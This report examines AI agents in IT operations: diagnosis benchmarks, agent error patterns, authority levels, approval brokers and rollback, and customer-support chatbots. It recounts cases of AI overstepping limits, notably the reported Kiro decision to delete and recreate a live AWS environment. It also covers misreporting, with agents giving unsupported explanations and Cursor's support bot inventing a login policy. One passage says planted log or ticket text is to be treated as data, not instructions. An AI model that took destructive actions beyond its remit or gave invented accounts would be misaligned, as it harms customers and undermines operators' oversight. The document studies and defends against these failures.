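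Claude Opus 4.7 led with that score in May 2026, followed by GPT-5.5 at 46%. Longer investigations weren't more accurate. GPT-5.5 took 31 turns on average, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview took 83 and scored 30%. Agents that kept looking tended to add other symptoms to their list of causes, or the tool the testers had used to create the fault. Blaming the tool is partly a product of the test, since fault-injection tools seldom cause real outages.

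In later results from Artificial Analysis, GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest, at 56.2%. GPT-6 Astra took the fewest turns, 12.9 on average, but wasn't among the top three scorers.

On Edge Delta's *RCA Bench*, by contrast, GPT-6 Astra was right in all 108 trials, and Gemini 4 Argon has since matched it. The agent looks for the code change that caused an incident. Some incidents have no such change, and twelve include harmless changes that look like the cause. Edge Delta sells monitoring software and wrote the test itself, so the result needs independent confirmation. Finding a faulty code change is also a narrower task than searching an entire system for the cause. The perfect score does suggest that the newest models can reject a plausible cause when the evidence rules it out, which many older models failed to do.

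AIOpsLab, a Microsoft test environment, covers detection and repair as well as diagnosis. Microsoft's *Leaderboard* for it includes results for GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, which are now outdated. GPT-4's diagnosis score ranged from 36% to 83% depending on the agent software used with it. These scores appear to be based on about a dozen tasks, so a handful of answers could account for the gap.

### Right answers with wrong explanations

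All of these scores depend on the final answer, and an agent can reach a correct one by bad reasoning. In *OpenRCA 2.0*, Fang, Yang and colleagues (2026) set out to measure how often this happens, using 500 cases with deliberately injected faults. Because they knew what each fault was and where it occurred, they could trace its effects step by step to the symptom that users saw. This gave them a verified causal path to compare with each agent's explanation.

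A paper published in June 2026, before GPT-6 Astra came out, tested 11 leading language models. On average, the agents named at least one truly faulty service in 76.0% of cases. They connected that service to the symptom by a verified path in only 61.5% of cases, so about a fifth of the correct answers lacked a sound explanation. They found the exact set of causes in 20.7% of cases, so a company could truthfully advertise the same agents as 76% or 21% accurate, depending on the measure it chose.

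Other researchers have found the same problem. *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026) reports that agents were better at identifying the services involved in a failure than the links between them. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) describes three investigations in which the agent named the right component and cause but collected none of the evidence that the test required. Similarly, *DataTrace* (2026) cites a study of coding agents, AgentLens, which found that between 0.5% and 23.2% of successful repairs, depending on the model, came from a chaotic or unverified process.

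The explanation matters because it determines the repair. Suppose an agent correctly blames the payment service but says it has too little memory for a busy day. An engineer who believes this will add memory. Payments will speed up, but the cache will keep growing and the service will fail again that night. An agent that traced the problem to the new release would have recommended a rollback. Both agents would get full marks on a test that scores only whether they named the service that failed.

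A wrong path can also hide part of the damage. If the agent leaves out the repeated checkout requests, the team may roll back the release and close the incident while a long queue of old requests is still slowing payments. A correct diagnosis reached by luck is also no evidence that the agent will be right next time.

Some tests score a diagnosis by comparing its wording with a reference answer. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026) points out that similar wording can hide a partly wrong diagnosis. For example, "The payment service ran out of memory because of high traffic" can be partly wrong and still share most of its words with the correct explanation.

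### How agents go wrong

Kim and colleagues looked for the mistakes that led to wrong diagnoses. They gave all 335 OpenRCA failures to five models from 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Solar Pro 2 and GPT-OSS 120B). Another AI model labelled the mistakes in each run, and people verified the labels. A run could contain several kinds of mistake.

| Mistake | Share of runs |
|---|---|
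| Gave the data a meaning that it didn't have | 71.2% |
| Skipped a relevant measurement or component | 63.9% |
| Took a symptom for the root cause | 39.9% |
| Used only one kind of data, usually metrics | 26.9% |
| Looked at the wrong time, mostly through time-zone errors | 23.3% |
| Accepted a finding without checking it against other data | 18.6% |

In the most common mistake, the agent retrieves real numbers but invents a plausible cause that they don't support. For example, it might see memory use rise from 60% to 70%, as it does every afternoon, and report a memory leak. The agent did run the query and the figures are correct, so an engineer who checks only those will miss the error.

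Kim and colleagues blame the agent's design rather than the models, because all five models made the two most common mistakes in over half of their runs. But models of the same generation can share a failing, which weakens this argument. GPT-5.2 scored higher in the original agent, which suggests that a newer model helps even without a new design, though its score was still low at 22%. Better instructions did little for Claude Sonnet 4. When the prompt told it to state a hypothesis for each type of measurement, it looked at more data but misread the data about as often. When the researchers described the common mistakes in the prompt, its output acknowledged the warnings, but it still made the mistakes.

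Instructions can even make diagnoses less accurate. Gopal and Krishnan's system followed a five-step procedure that included a rule favouring the earliest abnormal reading, on the reasonable theory that causes come before effects. In one part of the test, 53% of its predicted start times fell on the edge of the half-hour window, where no fault could have begun. Removing the rule cut that share to 15% and raised the number of solved cases from 11 to 19 out of 78. Gopal and Krishnan suspect that the first readings in a window were often still disturbed by the previous fault. These are small numbers from a single run, but the same error could occur in a real service that is still recovering from one incident when the next begins.

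Agents also make poor use of evidence they already have. *Cloud-OpsBench* reports that some agents retrieved a useful result but gave it too little weight, while others kept pursuing an explanation after the evidence had weakened it. For example, an agent might confirm that services can reach each other normally but fail to move on to the gateway that routes outside requests.

### Old mistakes and shared assumptions

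Agents often search an organisation's runbooks and past tickets, which can be wrong or out of date. Bilal and colleagues include outdated evidence among the new kinds of failure that language models bring to operations. For example, a runbook written before the payment team moved to a new database may direct the agent to a log that is no longer updated. The agent then finds no errors in the log and rules out the database as the cause.

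An experiment by Gopal and Krishnan suggests that written guidance helps more when it is based on real failures. They had a model derive diagnostic rules from its analyses of 70 failures with known causes, then used the rules on a sister system. The number of solved cases rose from 11 to 28 out of 78. When the same model wrote rules after seeing only the names of the faults and measurements, it solved 15. Those rules cited a measurement that never showed an abnormal reading in the system's data in 53 of 180 places, compared with 1 of 168 for the rules based on actual failures. A runbook that nobody has checked against real incidents could have similar gaps, even if it reads sensibly.

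Past misdiagnoses are harder to spot because they look like reliable precedents. Suppose payments slowed down in March, and an engineer restarted the service and closed the ticket, wrongly recording "network fault" as the cause. In June, an agent finds the ticket, sees the same symptoms and wrongly blames the network again. Its diagnosis goes into a second ticket, so the next agent finds two precedents for blaming the network.

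To prevent this, tickets should record whether anyone confirmed the cause, for instance by removing the fault and checking that it didn't return. An agent can use an unconfirmed diagnosis as an idea to test, but shouldn't count it as evidence. Runbooks need a review date and the version of the service they apply to, so the agent can flag any that predate a major change. Text planted in a log or ticket can also mislead an agent, so the system must treat all log and ticket text as data to analyse, never as instructions.

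Adding more agents gives less protection than it seems to, because they can share a source of error. Suppose three agents each get 30% of incidents wrong. If their errors were independent, all three would be wrong in under 3% of incidents. But if they share a time-zone setting that makes them all search the wrong hour of logs and misdiagnose 20% of incidents, all three will be wrong in at least 20%. For example, they might all find nothing unusual in the payment logs and wrongly agree that the payment service is healthy.

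Information can also get lost between agents. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), which covers agents in general rather than IT operations, identifies 1,430 runs with failures in using tools or evidence. In 300 of them, an agent ignored a relevant result or didn't share it with the agents that needed it. In the OpenRCA agent, the controller receives only the executor's summary, so it can't check whether the executor's code searched for the right thing. Kim and colleagues had the executor also return its code and full output, and gave it more of the controller's reasoning, which reduced communication failures by up to 15 percentage points. A second agent that checks the first should start from the raw data, without seeing the first agent's conclusion, and use a different source where possible.

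### What a diagnosis should record

An engineer can't repeat the whole investigation during an outage, and a fluent explanation is easy to accept. She needs a record that lets her check the important steps quickly. Zhao and colleagues recommend that it separate observed facts, each tied to a source and a period of time, from inferences with their uncertainty. It should also propose tests that could decide between competing explanations. For the payment incident, the record might look like this:

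| Type | Entry | Source or basis |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | The new payment release went live at 14:03 UTC | Release log |
| Fact | Memory use rose from 40% to 93% | Server metrics, 14:03–14:40 UTC |
| Inference, likely | The new release keeps data that it should discard | The timing, and long pauses in the program's log |
| Rival cause, less likely | A surge in customers filled the memory | Traffic rose only after payments slowed at 14:25 UTC |
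| Next test | Compare memory on a server that still runs the old release | Not yet done |

Each fact should link to the exact query and a saved copy of the result, because logs expire and dashboards change. A simple program outside the model can then rerun the query and compare the numbers. This would catch a made-up reading or a wrong time zone but not a false conclusion drawn from a correct reading, so inferences need separate entries that a person can challenge.

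A rival cause is useful even when it turns out to be wrong. An engineer who knows that the shop launched a big promotion at two o'clock can see at once which entry to question. If the record gave only the explanation the agent chose, she might not realise that the agent had considered traffic. The list should be short, and each rival cause should come with the evidence for and against it, or the agent will pad the record with unlikely causes.

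Sometimes the evidence doesn't support any single cause. Traversal's *OpenRCA Isn't Root Cause Analysis* argues that this is true of some OpenRCA cases, and that picking the labelled answer in such a case isn't diagnosis. Traversal sells a competing approach, though, and three engineers checked the cases for Xu and colleagues. Gopal and Krishnan found abnormal readings for the labelled component in 69 of the 70 cases they examined, but they concede that a model that already has the answer can justify it with evidence that wouldn't have singled it out. Whoever is right about OpenRCA, a real incident can easily leave too little data to identify a cause, and an agent should then be able to hand over its findings without naming one.

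OpenRCA's scoring discourages agents from declining to answer, because a wrong answer and no answer both earn zero. Under this rule, an agent that answered all 100 of a company's incidents and got 50 right would outscore one that answered only 45 and got 40 right, even though the first would send engineers after the wrong cause 50 times and the second only five.

A fairer rule subtracts a penalty for each wrong answer. If a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *c* points, an agent with probability *p* of being right should answer only when

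*p* > *c* / (1 + *c*)

With a penalty of 1, the agent should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. At that penalty, the first agent in the example scores 0 and the second scores 35. If a false lead does three times as much harm as a correct diagnosis does good, the threshold rises to 75%. The rule works only if the agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right, which the team has to check on past incidents.

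The company can also use those incidents as its own benchmark. The team should cut off the data at the time of the original alert, because later tickets and reviews contain the answer. It should score the cause, the causal path and the proposed repair separately. It should also include a few incidents whose cause nobody established, to see whether the agent abstains or makes up a cause.

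## When an AI system may change a running service: permissions, approval and rollback

An agent that traces the payment incident to the faulty release could also start the rollback itself, so customers could pay a few minutes sooner. But a wrong change can take down a service that was only slow, which is worse than wasting an engineer's time with a wrong diagnosis. IT departments therefore have to decide which changes an AI system may make, who approves them and how to undo them.

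### Five levels of authority

Zhao and colleagues define five authority levels and place each system by the strongest thing it does without a new human decision.

| Level | What the system may do | What people do | Minimum safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0: offline analysis | Score, classify or rank the data it receives | Interpret the result and act | Valid data, and scores that match how often the system is right |
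| L1: advice | Retrieve, summarise, explain and recommend | Choose the evidence and carry out any action | A source for each claim, and stated uncertainty |
| L2: read-only investigation | Choose and run its own queries | Approve the conclusions and every change | Read-only tools, spending limits, a log and a stopping rule |
| L3: approved action | Prepare or carry out a limited action that a person has approved | Authorise each action | Precondition checks, a preview, approval and rollback |
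| L4: pre-approved reversible action | Detect, investigate and carry out reversible actions from an agreed list | Set the policy and review exceptions | Limits on each action, a small trial first, health checks and a kill switch |

In the payment incident, an L0 program ranks the payment service as the most likely location of the fault. An L1 assistant summarises the alerts and suggests a rollback, while an L2 agent finds the faulty release by running its own queries. At L3, the system rolls back the release once the engineer agrees. At L4, it rolls back the release at three in the morning under a rule that the payments team approved weeks earlier, and the engineer may not learn of it until later that morning.

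The biggest step is from L2 to L3, because the system then needs access that can do damage.

### Little evidence for systems that act

Zhao and colleagues placed 14 of the 22 language-model systems they audited at L1, six at L2, none at L3 and two at L4. They judged each system by what it did when its developers tested it, and if it was tested at two adjacent levels, they assigned it the higher one. They classed only four of the 22 as mitigation systems. One of these only wrote repair scripts, and another guided engineers who made every change themselves.

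The gap at L3 is odd, because a cautious organisation would probably try approved actions before autonomous ones. But it reflects the research Zhao and colleagues examined, not everything in use. For example, the 22 don't include Gemini CLI, which worked at L3 when it asked an engineer to approve a restart, or Google's AI Operator, which works at L4 when it handles minor incidents alone.

Nissist, one of the two L4 systems, works from troubleshooting guides and records of past repairs. It carries out the steps its tools support and leaves the rest to the on-call engineer. Its developers tested it with 20 on-call engineers and five incidents, but didn't analyse rollback. STRATUS, the other L4 system, can undo its own repairs, but its developers tested it only on benchmarks.

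Neither has the strongest grade of evidence on Zhao and colleagues' scale, a planned comparison in production that measures both recovery and harm. Twelve of the 22 systems have the next grade down, a deployment or user study, but mostly for advice or investigation. Such a study can show that people use a system without showing that services recover faster. The shortage of top-grade evidence is partly unavoidable, because to measure the harm from autonomous repairs, researchers must let a system make them on a service that customers rely on.

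Narya, the only system in the survey with the strongest grade, predates language-model agents. It predicts failures that would affect virtual machines (simulated computers that share physical ones) and takes one of a small set of preventive actions. Its developers ran nine experiments in production and compared outcomes over fifteen months. Zhao and colleagues say the evidence is strong because the narrow choice of actions made the results easy to measure. Narya's results therefore don't show how reliable an agent that composes its own commands would be, but its method would suit an agent that chooses from a short list.

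### The assurance contract

Bilal and colleagues reviewed 185 sources and found a similar gap. The evidence is fairly strong for systems that read data and diagnose faults, and much weaker for those that change settings or run without supervision. To close the gap, they propose an "operational assurance contract", which sets out what a system may use and what it must satisfy at each level. They define the authority at level *k* as

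*A*ₖ = (read toolsₖ, write toolsₖ, gatesₖ)

The gates are part of the definition, so a department can't raise a system's level just by giving it another tool. The full contract also covers evidence, budgets, rollout, rollback and audit. For the payment service, an L3 contract might look like this:

| Term | Entry for the payment rollback |
|---|---|
| Permitted tools | Read monitoring data and the release log; roll back the payment service |
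| Required evidence | Release time, memory trend and a comparison with the old release |
| Gates | No other change in progress; the on-call engineer approves |
| Budget | One attempt, lasting no more than 30 minutes |
| Rollout | Two instances first, then the rest |
| Rollback | Stop and page the engineer if the first two don't recover |
| Audit | Keep the evidence, the approval and every command |

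Zhao and colleagues' ladder records what each system did in a test, so it is better for comparing systems, but the contract is better for running one because an engineer can turn each entry into a rule that software enforces. The contract also separates permission to draft a change from permission to apply it. On the ladder, L3 covers both preparing and carrying out an approved action, yet Zhao and colleagues placed the system that wrote repair scripts at L1. A system that only drafts changes needs no write access, so a department can let it draft changes much earlier than it lets a system apply them.

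Bilal and colleagues present the contract as their own synthesis, not as a tested method. They point out that network engineers have long used programs to check whether a change would cut off part of a network. Those programs are a good reason to build a gate, but they don't show that a language-model agent has ever worked safely behind one.

### One rollback through the gate

An approval gate must be outside the model, because a model can fail to follow an instruction in its prompt. Zhao and colleagues put a broker, a program that checks and forwards requests, between the agent and the systems it works on. The broker also holds the passwords and keys, so the agent never has access to them. For example, if the payment service runs as 40 identical instances (running copies of the program), the agent might send the broker a request to replace the new release, 52, with release 51.

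The broker first checks the agent's identity and permissions. The agent should have its own account, so that the log records its actions separately from an engineer's. That account should have permission to roll back the payment service but not, for instance, to delete it.

The broker then checks the preconditions. Release 51 must still be available, and release 52 must still be running, since an engineer may have started a rollback while the agent was investigating. The broker must also check whether release 52 changed the format of stored payments. If it did, release 51 may be unable to read the newest records, and the rollback could break a service that is slow but still working.

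The impact estimate covers what would happen if the action failed. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes three checks that a cloud provider's network software makes before a repair. The software works out which services and customers a failure would affect, whether enough spare equipment remains, and whether other work in progress could make the damage worse. If the estimate exceeds a set limit, the software blocks the action and calls a person.

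The engineer then sees the evidence beside a preview of the change, which would roll back release 52 to release 51 on two instances and then on 38 more. The preview should come from the broker, because the agent's own summary might leave something out. Her approval should cover only this change to this service and should expire after perhaps ten minutes. If the agent alters the request or the service changes before the rollback runs, the broker has to request approval again. An engineer who gets too many requests may start approving them without reading them, so the other checks can't depend on her attention.

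After approval, the broker changes two instances and checks their health. Zhao and colleagues warn that a successful reply to a command doesn't show that the service has recovered. For payments, the check should measure speed, errors and queue length.

The length of the check matters too. Release 52 went live at 14:03, but payments didn't slow until 14:25, when the cache had filled much of the memory. Restarting an instance empties its cache, so even one still running release 52 would look healthy for about twenty minutes. A five-minute check of payment speed therefore can't show whether the rollback removed the fault. Memory use is a better test. On release 52 it rose from 40% to 93% in 37 minutes, about 1.4 percentage points a minute, so ten minutes of flat memory use on the two instances would be good evidence that the fault was gone. But customers would be waiting all that time, so the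 team may prefer to check for errors for two minutes, continue the rollout and keep watching memory.

If a health check fails after an ordinary change, the broker should restore the previous state without waiting for anyone. Here the previous state is release 52, which is also faulty, so the broker should stop after two instances and page the engineer.

### How reach and reversibility decide who approves

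The full procedure would be excessive for a small repair, such as restarting one of the 40 payment instances when it stops responding. The restart removes 2.5% of the service's capacity for about a minute, and the other 39 instances can take over the work. A restart is irreversible because it wipes the program's memory, but if the instance stores nothing of lasting value, the only loss is evidence about the fault, which the agent can save first.

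A team can approve such restarts in advance, with limits. For example, the agent may restart one instance at a time, up to three times an hour, and only while the others are healthy. The hourly limit also keeps repeated restarts from hiding a fault. Without it, an agent could keep restarting instances of release 52 for days without anyone learning that the release was bad. Zhao and colleagues note that any method that restarts an instance assumes the instance is replaceable. An instance that holds the only copy of customers' shopping baskets is not replaceable.

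A database failover needs much more care. Suppose a payment database has a main copy that records new payments and a standby copy that receives them a few seconds later. A failover makes the standby the main copy. If the standby is four seconds behind and the shop takes 50 payments a second, about 200 payments will be missing after the switch. Switching back doesn't solve the problem, because by then customers have made new payments that exist only on the new main copy. Someone has to merge the two sets of records, and if the old main copy is still accepting payments, the differences between them keep growing.

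Before a failover, the gate should measure how far behind the standby is and block new payments to the old copy. The on-call database engineer should approve the switch. If the switch would lose payments, a manager accountable for those payments should also approve it. The agent can still save them time by collecting these facts.

The level also depends on how the team has set up the service. If the database confirms a payment only after both copies have it, a failover loses no confirmed payments. A team that rehearses such failovers every month could reasonably approve them in advance.

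| Action | Reach | Can the team undo it? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart one of 40 instances | 2.5% of capacity | Little or nothing to undo | Approved in advance, with limits |
| Roll back the payment release | All payments | Yes, unless the format of stored data changed | On-call engineer |
| Delete one customer's records | One customer | Only from a backup | Manager responsible for the data |
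| Fail over to a standby that is behind | All payments | Not fully | Database engineer and a payments manager |

### What STRATUS guarantees

STRATUS is a system designed to make failed repairs harmless. Several of its agents can only read data, and a separate repair agent makes changes with support for undoing them. Its guarantee, called Transactional Non-Regression, borrows from database transactions, in which a group of changes either all take effect or all disappear. Similarly, if a repair fails, STRATUS reverses it, so the service should end up no worse than before.

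The guarantee holds only under three assumptions, which Zhao and colleagues call writer exclusivity, faithful undo and bounded risk. Writer exclusivity means nothing else changes the service during the repair. But during an outage, a checkout engineer may be adjusting a setting while other software adds servers. Undoing the agent's repair could then erase those changes or leave an untested mixture of old and new settings. A department can lock the service against other changes during a repair, but engineers need a way to break the lock in an emergency.

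Faithful undo means that reversing an action restores the earlier state. This works for many settings, but not for a refund that has reached a customer's bank, an email sent to users or the deletion of data that has no backup. Bounded risk limits the harm that a repair can do before the system reverses it. Some harm remains, because a customer who couldn't pay before the reversal may have bought elsewhere.

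Any such guarantee also depends on what the system counts as "worse". Suppose an agent gets payments moving by switching off a slow fraud check. Payments speed up and errors fall, so a system that monitors only speed and errors will keep the change. The department has to include the fraud check among the conditions a repair must preserve.

### Claims of autonomous repair at hyperscale

Some newer claims go far beyond benchmarks. *From Reactive to Autonomous* (Malik, 2026) describes a cloud network with over 12 million devices and about 3,000 incidents a day. Over 18 months, its operators moved from scripts and rules to agents that act without approval. Malik, who works on networking at Microsoft Azure, reports that the agents resolve 96.6% of "qualified" incidents on their own, that the average time to resolve an incident fell from 10.2 hours to five minutes, and that the agents caused no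 incidents in the two most severe classes.

The 96.6% figure depends on which incidents qualify. The agents handled 12 categories at first and 47 six months later, but Malik doesn't give the share of the 3,000 daily incidents that fall into them. The agents would resolve about 48% of all incidents if half fall into those categories, and under 10% if a tenth do.

The fall in resolution time has a similar weakness. The 10.2-hour figure covers common kinds of incident before the change, while the five-minute figure leaves out incidents that the agents couldn't resolve. A large improvement may still be real, because even if the remaining 3.4% of qualified incidents took 10.2 hours each, the average for all of them would be about 26 minutes. But the operators also standardised their rules and spent three months reorganising their monitoring data. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how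 much of the gain came from the agents and how much simpler scripts would have achieved on the better data.

The safety record is hard to interpret without a count of the agents' actions. If the agents had made 300 changes without a severe incident, the true rate of severe incidents could still be as high as about one in 100 changes, at 95% confidence. After 300,000 changes without one, the upper limit would be about one in 100,000. Malik's companion paper on the system's design reports that fewer than 5% of repairs were unnecessary and that none of those affected customers, but it also gives no counts. At 1,000 repairs a day, a 5% rate would mean 50 unnecessary changes a day to a working network.

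By Zhao and colleagues' standards, this is evidence from a deployment, but it lacks the controlled comparison that Narya had. The claims are plausible for routine faults in network equipment, where the same repair works many times and software can check the result. They only weakly support giving an agent the same freedom over a payment system. Buyers should also ask what a vendor means by a level. On Malik's scale, an agent that acts alone in approved categories is level 3, and a level 4 agent can revise its own procedures.

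A department can gather better evidence on its own services. Zhao and colleagues recommend replaying past incidents first, then running the agent in shadow mode, where it investigates live incidents but can't change anything. Engineers can compare its proposals with what they did, but they can't see what its repairs would have done. The agent can then carry out approved actions, starting with one that should be frequent, reversible and easy to test automatically, such as restarting a single instance. Once that action has a good record, the team could assign eligible incidents at random to the agent or an engineer and compare recovery times and side effects.

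An agent should lose authority as readily as it gains it. In Malik's design, too many failures in one category automatically reduce the agent's authority for that category, and a general rise in failures can return the whole system to only giving advice. Zhao and colleagues would also return an agent to shadow mode after a significant change in its tools or monitoring data. A new version of the model should also send the agent back to shadow mode, because the agent built its earlier record with a different version.

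### The AWS outage of December 2025

A well-known dispute over an AI agent's permissions concerns AWS, Amazon's cloud business. In February 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that engineers had let Kiro, an Amazon AI coding tool, change a system that customers use. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours.

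The newspaper also reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineers using them and gave the tools the same permissions. The engineers didn't need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require. Several employees described another incident, involving a tool called Amazon Q Developer. A senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable" and said engineers had let the AI resolve an issue on its own.

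Amazon said publicly that the cause was "misconfigured access controls", not AI, and that the same problem could arise with any developer tool or manual action. The outage affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customers contacted the company about it. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer had used a role, or set of permissions, that was broader than expected, and that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before it acts. Amazon called the claim of a second AWS outage "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the other event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

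The two accounts conflict less than this suggests. Amazon concedes that AI tools were involved, though it calls this a coincidence. In its public reply, it doesn't address whether Kiro deleted the environment or how long the outage lasted. If both accounts are broadly right, either a narrower role, which would have blocked the deletion, or a less drastic plan would have prevented the outage. Zhao and colleagues' definition of a root cause favours Amazon's explanation, since the broad role existed before Kiro made its choice and could have been corrected.

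Amazon's account implies that an agent should never inherit an engineer's permissions. It needs its own narrow role that cannot delete live systems, even if the engineer can. This restriction matters more for an agent than for an engineer, a difference Amazon overlooks when it compares AI with other tools. An engineer with too many permissions uses only a few of them and is unlikely to consider deleting a live system to fix a small fault. An agent searching for a solution may consider anything its role allows. This argument is based on how agents work, and Amazon says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools.

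The newspaper's account also implies a need for independent approval. Kiro requests authorisation by default, but the approval isn't independent if it comes from the engineer who assigned the task. That engineer may already trust the plan, or may have switched the requests off to save time. A second person should have to approve any destructive action after seeing every resource it would remove.

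AWS afterwards introduced mandatory peer review for access to production (live) systems and gave staff more training. The Stack points out that Amazon didn't say who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by an agent. Reviewing access is also weaker than reviewing actions, because the colleague who approves access doesn't see the changes an agent later proposes, such as a deletion.

A second dispute followed in March, after outages in Amazon's online shop. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, relays a *Financial Times* report that a senior vice president planned to require more senior engineers to sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level staff. Amazon denied that any such requirement existed. It said that only one of the incidents under discussion was related to AI, that none involved AI-written code, and that AWS was not involved. Whether or not Amazon planned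 it, a rule based on the engineer's rank and the use of AI would be hard to apply, because someone has to declare that AI helped. It would also let a senior engineer's agent delete a live system without anyone else's approval. Basing the approval requirement on what a change can do avoids both problems.

### Retries that prolong an outage

An action that is harmless once can cause an outage if software repeats it too often. In the payment incident, checkout made the problem worse by resending requests that had received no answer. Retries multiply when several layers of software make them. If a phone app, a website and a payment service each try up to three times, one tap on "Pay" can send 27 requests to the database.

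Microsoft's outage of 12 and 13 November 2026, which cut off email for almost 24 hours, shows how hard it can be to restore an overloaded service. Microsoft said AI wasn't the cause, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes for outage affecting Outlook, Teams, and Microsoft 365*. Realitatea Financiară's *Microsoft își cere scuze pentru pana globală* (2026) reports that the company blamed a recent network change. Microsoft later cited three separate problems that occurred together, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026).

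During the Microsoft 365 outage, Microsoft said that some servers had failed automated health checks and become unavailable. According to Business Standard's *Microsoft 365 outage continues as company sees limited recovery in services* (2026), the company traced the overload to a shortage of available servers rather than a general rise in traffic. It also warned that restarted services could stop responding again once traffic reached them. Realitatea Financiară reports that Microsoft restored services gradually to avoid this.

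An agent that restarts unhealthy servers could easily make an outage worse. Suppose ten servers are each working at 90% of capacity and two of them fail their health checks. If the agent restarts both at once, the other eight have to work at 112.5% of capacity. They start to fail too, so the agent restarts them as well. Each restart looks like a small, safe, pre-approved action, but together the restarts remove capacity that the service needs.

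The gate therefore has to limit the total across all agents and other automation. Malik's design caps how often agents act and how many devices they can affect at once. A team could also set a minimum number of servers that must stay in service, and make the agent stop and call an engineer when several servers fail together, since the failures probably share a cause that a restart won't fix. Servers returning to service should receive only a little traffic at first. Programs that resend requests should wait longer after each failure, with slight random variation so that they don't all retry at once.

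Retrying after a missing reply creates a different danger, because the first request may have worked. Suppose an agent asks for ten more servers, gets no reply and asks again. The service may now have twenty more. "Set the number of servers to 50" is safer than "add ten servers", because repeating it changes nothing. Engineers call such an action idempotent, and each tool in Malik's system declares whether its action has this property. A payment or refund can carry a unique reference number, so that the receiving system ignores a second copy. For anything else, the agent should check the current state before it tries again, and hand the decision to an engineer if it can't.

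## How virtual agents answer users, act on accounts and hand over to staff

In the payment incident, an engineer who knows the service can refuse a bad rollback. When a virtual agent resets a password, the only person in the conversation is the user, who wants the reset and may not own the account. The agent therefore needs checks on who is asking and what that person may see or change, and a way to pass the conversation to staff when it can't help.

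There are useful public records of four failures. Three affected customers of Air Canada, the software maker Cursor and Instagram. The fourth, inside Instagram's owner Meta, involved advice to employees. The customer cases are also relevant to IT departments, because a wrong answer or a weak identity check can do similar damage at work.

### From a request to a closed ticket

The employee who came back from holiday types "I can't get in." She may have locked her account or forgotten her password, or the login service may be down for everyone. The agent can check whether the service is running and ask her a question if the cause is still unclear. But *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) found that some models settled on an early guess about a vague request instead of asking the user to clarify it.

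The system then has to establish who she is, find articles she is allowed to read and write an answer from them. If she wants a change, it must also decide whether the rules allow the change, make it or refuse, and confirm the result. It may need to hand her over to staff at any point.

| Step | What the system decides | How it can fail | What can catch the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise the need | What the user wants and how urgent it is | It treats an attack as a routine fault | Fixed triggers that alert staff |
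| Identify the user | Whether she is who she claims to be | It accepts facts that a stranger could know | An identity check outside the model |
| Retrieve articles | Which articles are relevant and open to her | It finds an outdated or restricted one | Expiry dates and a permission filter |
| Answer | What to tell her | It invents an instruction | A comparison with the article |
| Act or refuse | Whether the rules allow the change | It uses its own wider permissions | A check of the user's rights |
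| Confirm | Whether the problem is solved | It closes the ticket because she stopped typing | A test of the account, and her reply |
| Hand off | Who takes over | Nobody is watching the queue | A time limit and a visible route to staff |

A department should authorise answers and actions separately. It could let the agent answer from approved articles on the first day and add actions one at a time. In IT Brew's *How to protect the self-service portal from vulnerabilities*, Ramy Rahman, an engineer at the security company ArmorCode, suggests using AI for software licences and permissions, because staff can quickly revoke a wrong licence. His reasoning works better for licences than for permissions, because an employee with access to the wrong folder can copy its files before anyone revokes the access.

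The agent will often ask "Shall I reset your password?" and wait for a yes. The person approving the reset is the one who asked for it, and an attacker would also say yes, so this confirmation does not amount to having a human in the loop. On Zhao and colleagues' scale of authority, such a reset belongs at L4, with actions the organisation approved in advance, and needs the safeguards of that level.

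### Outdated and invented answers

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two flights and applied, but the airline refused because its policy ruled out applications after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages, with the rest for interest and fees.

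Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's information. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was part of the airline's own website. The chatbot's reply contained a link to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal found that Moffatt had no reason to know which part of the site was accurate and shouldn't have had to check one against the other. A link to the source helps an engineer looking for errors, but it doesn't protect a user who reasonably assumes the answer summarizes the page.

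Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, so the tribunal had no evidence that a language model had invented the policy, though commentators often cite the case as an example of that. The conversation also took place before ChatGPT came out, so an employee may have written a wrong reply or failed to update an old one.

In the Cursor case, the virtual agent did invent a policy. In April 2025, customers of this AI coding tool found that it logged them out when they switched devices. One wrote to customer support, and "Sam" replied by email that the logouts were expected under a new login policy. According to eWeek, the email limited customers to "one device per subscription". *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Sam was an AI system and that the policy didn't exist. Some customers reportedly cancelled before Michael Truell, a co-founder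 of the company, apologised.

The logouts came from a bug that created unwanted sessions on slow connections, according to Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*. The support bot blamed an invented policy instead, which misled a customer and explained away a fault report that engineers needed. If a virtual agent tells fifty employees that a broken login is a security feature, the IT department may not learn of the incident until somebody complains elsewhere.

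An invented policy and an outdated one need different controls. To catch an invented policy, software can compare each claim in a draft answer with the retrieved articles and withhold the answer if any claim is unsupported. The agent should then tell the user that it doesn't know and offer a member of staff. This check will sometimes be wrong, especially if another language model does the comparing, but it could have stopped an email about a policy that appeared in no document.

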